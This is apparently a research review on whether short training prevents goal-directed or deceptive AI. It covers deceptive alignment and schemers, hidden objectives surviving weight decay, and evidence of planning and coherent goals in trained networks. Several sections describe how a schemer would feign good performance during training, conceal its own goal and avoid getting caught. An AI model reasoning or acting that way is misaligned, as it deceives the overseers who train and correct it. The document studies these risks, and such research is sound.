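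Turner gave two pieces of evidence, early stopping and distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a network to match the full output probabilities of a larger network. The smaller network then reaches a substantially lower loss than ordinary training to convergence would give it, which shows that better weights existed and ordinary training did not find them. Turner added that theory is still far from precise enough to justify reasoning confidently about which algorithms minimise loss. He cited a leading result, which he considered impressive, that could guarantee an error rate of at most 2.7 per cent on a simple digit-recognition task where the actual rate was 2 per cent.

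Distillation matters more here than early stopping because it concerns networks that have converged. If ordinary training misses better solutions even after it converges, its shortness isn't the main reason. Turner's objection therefore weakens the prediction that training will produce an agent because agents predict better, but it doesn't support the idea that longer training would produce one.

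Evan Hubinger replied that training selects for some combination of low loss and inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions before others that fit the data equally well. Nobody knows the exact trade-off, so he proposed to hold one of the two fixed and study the other:

minimise loss(m), subject to cost(m) ≤ c

minimise cost(m), subject to loss(m) ≤ ℓ

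Here m is a candidate network and cost(m) measures how strongly inductive bias works against it. Hubinger usually uses the second form, with ℓ set at the performance he expects of powerful future models, and asks which kind of network meets that standard most easily. He accepts that a model can do well in training without thinking about training. But he expects good performance on the tasks that matter to require a great deal of reasoning, because complete memorisation is very unlikely.

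Turner denied that anyone knows that training selects on this combination, at least in the sense that Hubinger's arguments require. He described each update as moving the weights in the direction that most steeply reduces the average loss over a batch, starting from the current weights. This procedure does not compare finished networks. Another participant suggested that the real disagreement was about reachability, since gradient descent might not arrive at an algorithm even if that algorithm would score well.

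In Hubinger's framing, stopping a given network sooner raises ℓ, which allows networks that predict somewhat worse and leaves more of the choice to inductive bias. But developers can reach the same ℓ with a large network that they stop early or a small one that they train for longer. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on exam questions, which suggests that the loss a model has reached matters more than its distance from its own converged loss. If goal-directedness follows the same pattern, stopping a very large model well short of convergence gives no protection against it.

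### Slack

Carlsmith treats the strength of this pressure as a variable. He uses the term "slack" for how far training tolerates a model that scores below the best achievable level. He discusses it in the section "On 'slack' in training" and returns to it whenever an argument rests on a small difference in performance. When there is little slack, a slight disadvantage is a good reason to expect that training will not produce a certain kind of model, but with a lot of slack such a model remains possible.

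Whether slack makes an agent more or less likely depends on how well an agent performs compared with other solutions:

| | Little slack | A lot of slack |
|---|---|---|
| An agent scores slightly better | Training tends to select it | Training may settle for something else |
| An agent scores slightly worse | Training tends to remove it | It may survive |

The argument from short training covers only the top row. Carlsmith thinks the bottom row may apply to schemers. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. If it also tries to undermine its developers during training, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith notes that deceptive policies can fare notably worse when training leaves little slack. He also says that people who expect scheming to be easy picture a permissive training process that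 lets such behaviour go unpunished.

Carlsmith estimates the handicap for a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten of these steps, the schemer uses about 0.1 per cent of its computation to do so. It may also save parameters, because its own goal can be simpler than the one its developers intended. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001 per cent. On these figures the handicap is a thousand times as large as the saving, but shares of computation and parameters are not directly comparable, and he calls the calculation hazy.

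Carlsmith also offers what he calls the "not your passion" argument. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one for a distant payment and the other because he loves it. The second would probably stack them better, because his tastes and habits are all about bricks. Likewise, a model whose machinery is directed at the task itself might outperform one that reasons its way to the task from a remote goal. Carlsmith finds this argument speculative and puts little weight on it.

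He then points out that other influences, such as how early developers stop training, could easily outweigh such differences. If they do, the cases for and against schemers both weaken, leaving a person with the probability they gave to schemers before considering these arguments. Carlsmith still gives some weight to one idea that early stopping doesn't affect, which is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme and so to perform well.

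Slack also differs from short training, because a long run can have plenty of slack if the scoring is undemanding, for example when overseers cannot tell good work from work that only looks good. Carlsmith compares schemers with other models that also pursue goals, so his figures do not measure how an agent would compare with a collection of habits.

### The reply from inductive bias

If early stopping leaves more of the outcome to inductive bias, the argument depends on what that bias favours. This question came up in the comments under *Deceptive Alignment*, a forum post presenting part of Hubinger and colleagues' work. The post describes a mesa-optimiser that works partly toward the training objective and partly toward its own. According to the post, this mixture should be unstable in the limit of training on diverse tasks. The network should either adopt the training objective or keep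 its own and serve the training objective for as long as that is useful.

Kaplan and colleagues found that efficient training stops well before convergence. A commenter who had read this finding asked whether a model might still be in the mixed state if developers stopped training at that point. The commenter assumed that a mesa-optimiser had formed and asked only how settled its aims were. Even if the answer is yes, short training would produce an agent with divided aims rather than no agent.

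Hubinger answered that training a huge model for a short time means relying on inductive bias to find the simplest model that fits the data. He considers mesa-optimisers, especially deceptive ones, to be "quite simple, compressed policies". On this account, short training could make them more likely.

He assumes in his reply that training reaches the solutions with the shortest descriptions first. The grokking experiments on invented facts are a counterexample. The general circuit in those experiments had less to store than the memorising circuit but appeared much later, so stopping early would have left the model with the memorising circuit.

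But those networks could memorise all their training questions, whereas a language model has far too little capacity to memorise trillions of tokens. This makes Hubinger's assumption more plausible for ordinary pretraining than the grokking results alone suggest.

It is harder to say whether a mesa-optimiser is simple. A procedure such as "consider the options and take the one that best serves the goal" is short to write down and covers endless cases, but it needs a model of the world to predict what each option would lead to and enough steps to carry out the search. Within a single pass, a transformer can perform only as many successive operations as its layers allow, and the experiments on chains of facts showed that longer chains need more layers. Transformers may therefore favour shallow rules that run in parallel, even where a search would have the shorter description. The commenter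 and Hubinger were writing with Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation in mind. Developers now train most published models for far longer, which reduces any effect of early stopping in either direction.

### What further training could remove

The argument also assumes that more training would bring a network closer to being an agent. A discussion of Othello-GPT gives some reason to doubt this. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It learned to work out the state of the board from the moves alone. A reader suggested freezing the layers that do this, then adding new layers and training only those to win. The resulting player might have to use the model of the board, and researchers could study how.

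The writer Gwern expected this to fail in the limit. An agent trained all the way to optimal play needs to know only what affects its choices, which can be very little. Gwern gave the example of a version of Othello in which pressing a button on the first turn wins the game. The optimal player presses the button and never learns anything about Othello. Chess endgame databases are a real example, since they play perfectly but contain no recognisable concepts of chess.

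Turner asked for a convergence result that applied to real networks, and for a reason why it would not matter that training stops early in practice. Gwern agreed that, outside simple problems such as Othello, most agents would not converge fully and would keep traces of their world models. But he described early stopping as a gimmick, one of several ways to keep a network from forgetting what it no longer needs. Turner answered that developers stop training language models early because full convergence wastes computation, and that arguments should therefore treat early stopping as the normal case.

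Turner describes what developers do in pretraining more accurately. The winning-button example also applies poorly to language models, because text has no single move that makes the rest of the subject irrelevant. The best possible predictor of human writing would have to know a great deal about the world. More important for the argument about short training, both expect a network whose training stops early to keep more of its world model than a fully converged one. A system that chooses actions by their expected effects needs a world model, so stopping early may preserve part of what an agent requires. Full convergence could replace a planner with something closer to a table of answers.

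Another comment under *Deceptive Alignment* concerns the objective itself. If a deceptive model behaves exactly as training rewards, small changes to its hidden objective make no difference to its outputs, so the loss exerts no pull on the weights that store it. Weight decay would go on shrinking them. In the usual form of weight decay, each update multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The share of an unused weight that remains after S updates is then about

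share = e^(−ηλS)

With illustrative values of 0.0003 for η and 0.1 for λ, 74 per cent remains after 10,000 updates and 1.4 per cent after the 143,000 updates of a Pythia run. Real runs lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. On this reasoning, a hidden objective would be more likely to survive a short run than a long one.

The commenter suggested that a capable model might avoid this by making those weights affect its output as well. Even if it didn't, weight decay might shrink a hidden objective without removing it. If the objective motivates the model to perform well, performance should drop once the objective has nearly vanished, and training would then restore the objective.

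### Conflicting habits and coherence

The remaining reason for premise 2 is that training ends before it has made the model's separate habits consistent with each other. This is somewhat plausible intuitively, because networks learn common patterns before exceptions, and different mechanisms may promote different answers at any point in training.

The argument also seems to fit a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. Someone with all three drinks can trade with it until it has the drink it started with and three fewer pennies. An agent with such inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards than it would with an easily available alternative. Optimisation that is strong and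 general enough should remove every such failure that an observer could readily predict.

The argument from short training depends on the claim that only sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. This does not follow from the claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 is consistent because it has so few decisions to make. A more capable system could be consistent because it learned one general rule before it learned many special ones. Induction heads are an example of a general rule that forms early. A system could also be consistent because it imitates someone who is.

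The word "appear" also matters in Yudkowsky's claim, because whether an agent looks coherent depends on what an observer can notice and which objectives the observer allows. For example, an agent that enjoys swapping drinks loses nothing by paying for each swap. If an objective can refer to the whole history of an agent's actions, any behaviour counts as pursuing some objective. A definition of a goal-directed agent therefore has to require an objective that stays the same across situations.

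A further difficulty is that Yudkowsky's claim is about optimisation for getting results, whereas pretraining optimises prediction. These can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that a training text has equal numbers of three kinds of writer:

| Writers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
| One third | Coffee | Cocoa | Tea |
| One third | Cocoa | Tea | Coffee |

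Suppose each writer has consistent preferences, but two thirds of writers prefer tea to coffee, two thirds prefer coffee to cocoa, and two thirds prefer cocoa to tea. A perfect predictor that knows nothing about a particular writer gives each of those answers a probability of two thirds, so its most likely answers are circular. It could break the circle by favouring tea over cocoa, but giving tea a probability of two thirds would raise its loss on that question by 0.23 nats. Longer pretraining would make such a model better at predicting writers' answers without making the preferences it expresses more consistent.

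Once the text reveals which kind of writer it comes from, the best prediction is the answer that fits that writer's other preferences. Pretraining therefore rewards consistency within a document, including in how the people in it pursue their goals, but gives a model no reason to keep the same preferences across documents. A pretrained model may well lack a stable objective of its own for this reason, which would still apply if the model were trained to convergence.

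Longer training does not consistently move models toward unity either. In the grokking experiments, a general method replaced memorised answers, which fits the argument's claim that consolidation comes late. But in the experiments with labelled images, memorised labels replaced a general copying rule.

### What pretraining rewards

David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), argues that pretraining is very unlikely to give a network long-term goals or situational awareness, by which he means the model's understanding that it is a model in training and that its actions affect how training will change it. This case against dangerous agents does not depend on stopping training early. Deceptive alignment requires both long-term goals and situational awareness, along with goals about the external world and an understanding of what the developers want. He expects pretraining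 to provide the last of these.

Pretraining scores each prediction separately, and the model's output at one position does not change the text that follows, so a model gains nothing by making a worse prediction now to improve a later one. A slightly longer-term goal would only make its predictions worse. Situational awareness doesn't help either, because predicting most internet text doesn't require it. Long-term goals and situational awareness are each useful for deception only if the other already exists, so the gradient should not point toward either.

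A small formula makes the last step clearer. Let g be how far ahead the model's goals reach and s how aware it is of its situation, and suppose that the benefit for training performance is

benefit = B · g · s − c · g

where B is the value of deception to a model that has both and c is the cost of distraction. The benefit of a small increase in g is B · s − c, which is negative until s exceeds c/B. The benefit of a small increase in s is B · g, which is zero while g is zero. A network that starts without either property stays where it is, however long training continues.

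This conclusion fails if something else raises s. Text about AI systems is now common, and information about how developers train these systems helps a model predict it. When Carlsmith asked GPT-4 what Hubinger means by deceptive alignment, it gave an accurate account. This shows only that text can supply part of what situational awareness requires, because a model must also apply that information to itself.

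Although pretraining scores each prediction separately, as Wheaton points out, it can still reward a network for preparing for later predictions. The output at one position does not affect later text, but the internal activity there does affect later predictions, because attention heads read it. Previous-token heads, for example, do work at one position that helps only when the same token comes up again. Pretraining still does not reward the network for influencing what comes next, which a goal about the external world would involve.

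For models trained further after pretraining, Wheaton relies on the order in which their properties develop. A pretrained model already has concepts such as following instructions and respecting ethical limits. If it understands what its developers want before it acquires its own goals, directing it toward what they want is the easiest change for training to make. He expects developers to train long-term goals deliberately, but only after starting with shorter-term ones. His conclusion is also limited to deception, and he sets aside models that pursue reward directly, which could be goal-directed and dangerous too.

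Training length enters his argument about pretraining only once, and there a shorter run would make deception easier, not harder. A deceptive model would have to wait until its developers stopped changing it, and pretraining runs through an enormous amount of text. The longer the run, the further into the future the model's goals would have to extend for waiting to be worthwhile.

The two arguments also predict different results from a single long training run. If short training prevents goal-directed agents, later checkpoints should be closer to agents than earlier ones, even when trained on the same kind of text. If Wheaton is right about what pretraining rewards, later checkpoints should be better predictors but have no long-term goals of their own. In that case, such goals should appear only when developers begin to train the model on the results of its actions.

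## Evidence of search, planning and coherent goals in trained networks

An induction head copies text and does not pursue goals, so its early formation does not show when a network could acquire them. A goal-directed agent has to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, compare them, and choose an action based on the comparison. Researchers have found computations of this kind in networks that play games, and more limited signs of them in language models. Others have measured whether a model behaves consistently enough to be described as pursuing one objective.

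### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs usually choose a move by search, trying out sequences of moves and replies. Leela Chess Zero, a leading program, combines search with a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token, so researchers can examine its activity square by square.

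Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that rules of thumb could not solve, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept 22,500 that the network solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4 on the third move, counting each player's turn as a move. If the network plays the knight move because it leads to checkmate, the network's activity on h4 should affect its choice.

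They tested this by activation patching, using altered positions that changed the stronger network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker one's. Replacing the activity on the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They did the same separately for each remaining square, except the first move's destination and the altered square. The most influential of these reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

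One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that single attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. It identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

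These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its next one, at least in difficult positions. But it was tested on only 2.5 per cent of the original puzzles. In 83 per cent of those tested, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn captures a sacrificed knight. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly with the position.

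A network can also look ahead without acting on the result, so a working planning mechanism is not enough to make it plan consistently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

This network's developers trained it to imitate the results of searches by an earlier model, so it learned to look ahead by predicting what a planner would do. Language models may learn something similar during pretraining, from text by people who planned what they wrote. But each chess example records the outcome of a search, while most text leaves out the reasoning behind it. Jenner and colleagues examined only the finished network, so their results do not show when look-ahead formed.

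### When a Sokoban agent learned to plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no search procedure. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

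The researchers trained probes to predict two things from the agent's internal activations at each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board alone. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

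The agent revised these routes when they were impossible or sent two boxes to the same target. It also planned better when it had more time. Bush and colleagues built levels in which an obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end, then made the agent stand still for a few steps before acting. The agent solved at least half the levels with a two-square corridor without extra steps, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor. A search that works back along the corridor would take longer for longer corridors, whereas a fixed rule of thumb should take the same time for any length.

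To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them directly:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the agent's activity at one square and w is the direction that a probe associates with a particular plan for that square. In levels with a short and a long path, the researchers added the direction for "never step here" along the short path and the direction for stepping onto the long path at its first square. The agent then solved the level by the longer path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they changed. With random directions, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent. When they changed the planned route of a box instead, the success rate was 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random directions.

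They also followed the agent through training, saving a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million of a 250-million-move run. The plans largely formed within this first fifth. At about the same time, the agent began to solve more levels when it had extra time to think. The plans were slightly more accurate by the end of the run, so later training refined a mechanism that had formed early.

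This is evidence that planning can develop before a network is close to convergence. But the conditions favoured planning. Sokoban rewards it directly, and the agent's architecture repeats its computation several times per move and stores its activity in a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

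The Sokoban agent has something like an objective. It connected boxes to targets on boards with extra boxes, and even on boards where the agent was missing and could not move anything. But it was consistent only across unfamiliar levels of one game, which is much narrower than holding one objective across unrelated situations.

### Planning ahead in a language model

Pretraining does not reward a model for reaching an outcome. *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, by the AI alignment writers habryka and dxu, discusses whether pretraining can still produce search within one pass through the network.

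dxu argues that a network represents a goal when describing the desired end state is simpler than listing rules for every step towards it. In noughts and crosses, a few rules are enough for perfect play. More complex settings have many more possible routes, so reasoning from the outcome is more efficient, unless it takes too much computation. dxu expected a chess network trained to imitate search to look beyond its next move, and the network that Jenner and colleagues studied does so.

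habryka doubts that pretraining on text has the same effect because, as Wheaton also argues, it never favours a token for making later tokens easier to get right. Someone solving a long problem might restate it every so often to keep it in mind, for example. A language model learns to do this only as far as people do it in writing, even if the model needs the reminder more than they do.

A commenter replied with the rule for the probability of a whole text:

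P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A model that gets every next-token probability right also gets the probability of every complete text right, so sampling from it would produce well-planned proofs as often as people write them. But this doesn't address habryka's point that pretraining doesn't reward a model for planning in ways that suit its own limitations. The argument assumes a perfect predictor of human planning, and a real model may need a different plan from the one a person would follow.

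Anticipating later words can improve the prediction of the next one. In rhyming verse, for example, the middle of a line often depends on the word the writer is aiming for at the end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced internal computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Time reported in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* that the researchers saw Claude plan a line of verse. At the break after a line ending in "grab it", the model already represented words that rhyme, and it wrote the next line to end with "rabbit".

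Here the model prepares for a particular outcome over a whole line of verse. This does not require a lasting objective, because the target comes from the poem and becomes irrelevant once the line is finished. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after pretraining, so the result does not establish which phase produced the ability, or how early it formed.

### Gradient descent inside the prompt

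A language model might also contain an optimiser that learns from the examples in its prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that transformers make their predictions using a calculation like gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks.

A simple case shows how attention could do this. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers x and y, and the model has to predict y for a new x. It could fit a weight w by reducing the squared error

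L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

prediction = η Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x)

An attention head can compute exactly this if it skips the usual step of converting its scores into weights that add up to one. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input to score how well they match, adds up the earlier answers weighted by those scores, and scales the total by η. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3 and η is 0.2, the match scores are 3 and 6, and the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The transformer's own weights do not change, because w exists only as part of the calculation.

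Even if some set of weights would let a transformer do this, training might not find it. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence from several groups, including von Oswald's, that transformers do learn gradient descent when trained on random linear regression problems. Every training example in those experiments requires fitting a line to data, which ordinary text rarely requires, so the result may not apply to language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) examines this question.

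Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, but it doesn't change the sum in the formula. This is evidence against the simple formula, though not against every more complicated form of gradient descent. Function vector heads also suggest a different mechanism, in which the model has already learned the task in pretraining and only has to recognize it from the prompt. A model could still use gradient descent for some prompts and recognition for others.

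If a language model did run gradient descent internally, it would technically be a mesa-optimiser, but it would be optimising its fit to the examples in one prompt, and its objective would change with the next. Researchers therefore have to look for a stable goal in behaviour across situations, because optimisation inside a network is not evidence of one.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, analysed language models' choices in a wide range of scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could account for them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a model that follows one prefers the outcome with the higher number. They also examined whether the models obeyed the expected utility rule. For a gamble that gives outcome A with probability p and otherwise outcome B, the rule is

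U(gamble) = p · U(A) + (1 − p) · U(B)

They report that the preferences of more capable models form more coherent structures, and they describe these as emergent value systems.

More capable models could also look more coherent simply because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose a model always ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, but misreads each question with probability e and then gives the opposite answer. The chance that its three answers form a circle is

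P(circle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If e is 20 per cent, 16 per cent of such sets of answers are circular. If e falls to 2 per cent, only 2 per cent are circular, although the model's preferences haven't changed and only its reading has improved. A model that answered at random would give circular answers 25 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues ask whether models merely parrot opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. The other difficulty is that consistent answers alone can't settle this, because a model that always imitated one consistent person would also answer consistently. Stated preferences would be better evidence of a goal if they also predicted what the model does during a task when nobody asks about its values.

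### Using abilities toward a given goal

Ability also complicates measurements of action, because a system that fails may be trying and unable to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

R is the model's average score, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R\* is the estimated score if the model fully used its abilities. For example, a model's goal-directedness is 0.5 if it builds a 16 cm tower on average, when random actions would build 15 cm and full use of its abilities would build 17 cm. A weak model can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

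Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on building towers from three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with an unreliable instrument. The error has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, so one measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is off by about 0.2 cm. They estimated each model's ability from how well it measured a block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it could build with measurements that accurate.

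Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took only one measurement of each and built a poor tower. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The models ranked fairly similarly across the four main tasks, so the measure seems to reflect a general property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

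The measure assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks and can combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that models nearly always took the right general approach, although on some tasks they needed a hint to look beyond their first idea. The tests covered only one simple environment and excluded reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show how current systems would perform.

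A low score also doesn't show that a model has no goals, because the test concerns only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements for that reason. Conversely, a model with no goals of its own could score high by pursuing whatever goal it is given.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about ability and combines behavioural tests with probes for goal-related information inside the network. The agent it studies coped well with changes to its environment that left the task equally hard. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, whereas a fully goal-directed agent would ignore them.

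### Systematic and random errors

A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to measure how coherent a model's failures are. They asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the error into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance):

error = bias² + variance

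error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A model's error-incoherence on a question is 0 if it always chooses the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers vary around a correct average.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random on questions that led to longer reasoning. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. Errors were again more random in the longer answers, although accuracy was about the same.

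The length itself may not cause this, because a model may reason for longer when it is unsure. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They did not investigate the mechanism. They also found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces the random part of the error, but a system that acts in the world often can't undo its first attempt.

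Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. On easy questions, their errors were also more systematic. On the hardest questions, their errors were, if anything, more random, but this trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that is random, so it can rise even as behaviour becomes more consistent. For example, if a small model has a systematic error of 0.30 and a random error of 0.10, while a large one has 0.02 and 0.03, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent. Yet the large model's answers vary less, and its total error is an eighth as large. The result can therefore be compatible with that of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model's preferences can become more consistent overall while a larger share of its few remaining errors is random.

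Systematic error isn't necessarily evidence of a goal. A model can consistently get the same date wrong without having a goal. Conversely, an agent with a fixed goal may vary its methods because it is uncertain which will work.

In a more direct test, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes to predict an optimiser's next step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each network then continued from its own predictions. As network size increased, the systematic error fell faster than the random error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If language models behave the same way, a model could have a fairly definite aim before it could act on it coherently.

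Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that a randomly chosen dynamical system will almost never optimise a fixed objective. But it will almost never copy text exactly either, and training produces good approximations of exact copying very early. They also restrict their conclusion to tasks where the training objective matches what developers want. Where it does not, they worry that systematic error will come to dominate as models improve.

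### Whether any study isolates training duration

| Study | What the researchers compared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Checkpoints of one Sokoban agent | Amount of training |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Language models of different capability | Many things at once |
| Everitt and colleagues | Eight released models from three companies | Many things at once |
| Hägele and colleagues | Qwen3 models, and small networks that imitate an optimiser | Mainly model size |

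None of these studies of language models varies training duration while holding model size and data fixed, so trends in coherence across models cannot isolate the effect of duration. A more capable model may have trained for longer, but it may also be larger, have better data, or have had more reinforcement learning. In the work of Hägele and colleagues, "longer" reasoning refers to how much a finished model writes before it answers, not how long it trained.

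Bush and colleagues come closest, because they followed one agent of fixed size. But because the agent learned by reinforcement, its training data changed as its play improved. They also measured planning within one game and did not test whether an agent keeps the same objective across different situations.

To isolate the effect of training length, researchers could train copies of one language model on the same mixture of text for different numbers of tokens, with a learning-rate schedule matched to each run. They could compare the copies' preferences and goal-directedness before any further training. They would also have to account for misread questions, since the longest-trained copy would probably misread the fewest and could look more coherent for that reason alone.

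## What reinforcement learning adds after pretraining

The argument from short training applies at most to the pretrained model, because developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. How much this weakens the argument depends on whether reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms or mainly strengthens existing ones, and on how behaviour changes as a run gets longer.

### Reward for whole answers

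*SRPO* (Kuaishou Kwaipilot Team, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-32B, an open pretrained model, on mathematics and programming problems. For each update, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 256 problems, and software scored all 8,192 answers. A correct mathematical answer earned 1 point and a partly correct one 0.2. A program earned 1 point if it passed every test and nothing otherwise. Answers also gained 0.2 for using the required format and lost 0.1 for mixing languages.

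The training program then compared each answer with the others to the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of one answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover the scores of all 32. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If 8 of the 32 answers are right, A_i is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one is right, its A_i is about 5.5, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 32 have the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. This happened with nearly half the problems in each batch until the team changed its method.

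In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model writes the text itself, and its score depends on how the answer turns out. Training can therefore reinforce habits that help the model even if people rarely write that way. habryka gives the example of restating a long problem partway through.

The model also trains on the same problems repeatedly. After each epoch, the Kwaipilot team removed the problems the model had solved on every attempt. They kept the ones it had always failed, because it might solve them later in training. Their run lasted just over 1,000 updates, compared with 143,000 for Pythia, but each update used thousands of answers of up to 10,000 tokens each.

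### A second training budget

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord describes a large shift by leading developers towards reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. One supplier's mix of work doesn't show how developers divide their computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

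Reinforcement learning can still take a very small share of training compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) used to train a released model. Reinforcement learning took 763, or 1.4 per cent of the listed total, which excludes discarded runs. The main phase of continued pretraining took about 25,000, and fine-tuning on example answers took about 17,000. The released model's reinforcement learning run lasted only 40 updates.

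At the other extreme, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. The share of problems the model solved followed an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Reinforcement learning therefore converges in its own way, towards a maximum success rate on a set of problems, and larger models had a higher maximum. Developers can choose how close to get to that maximum, regardless of how early they ended pretraining.

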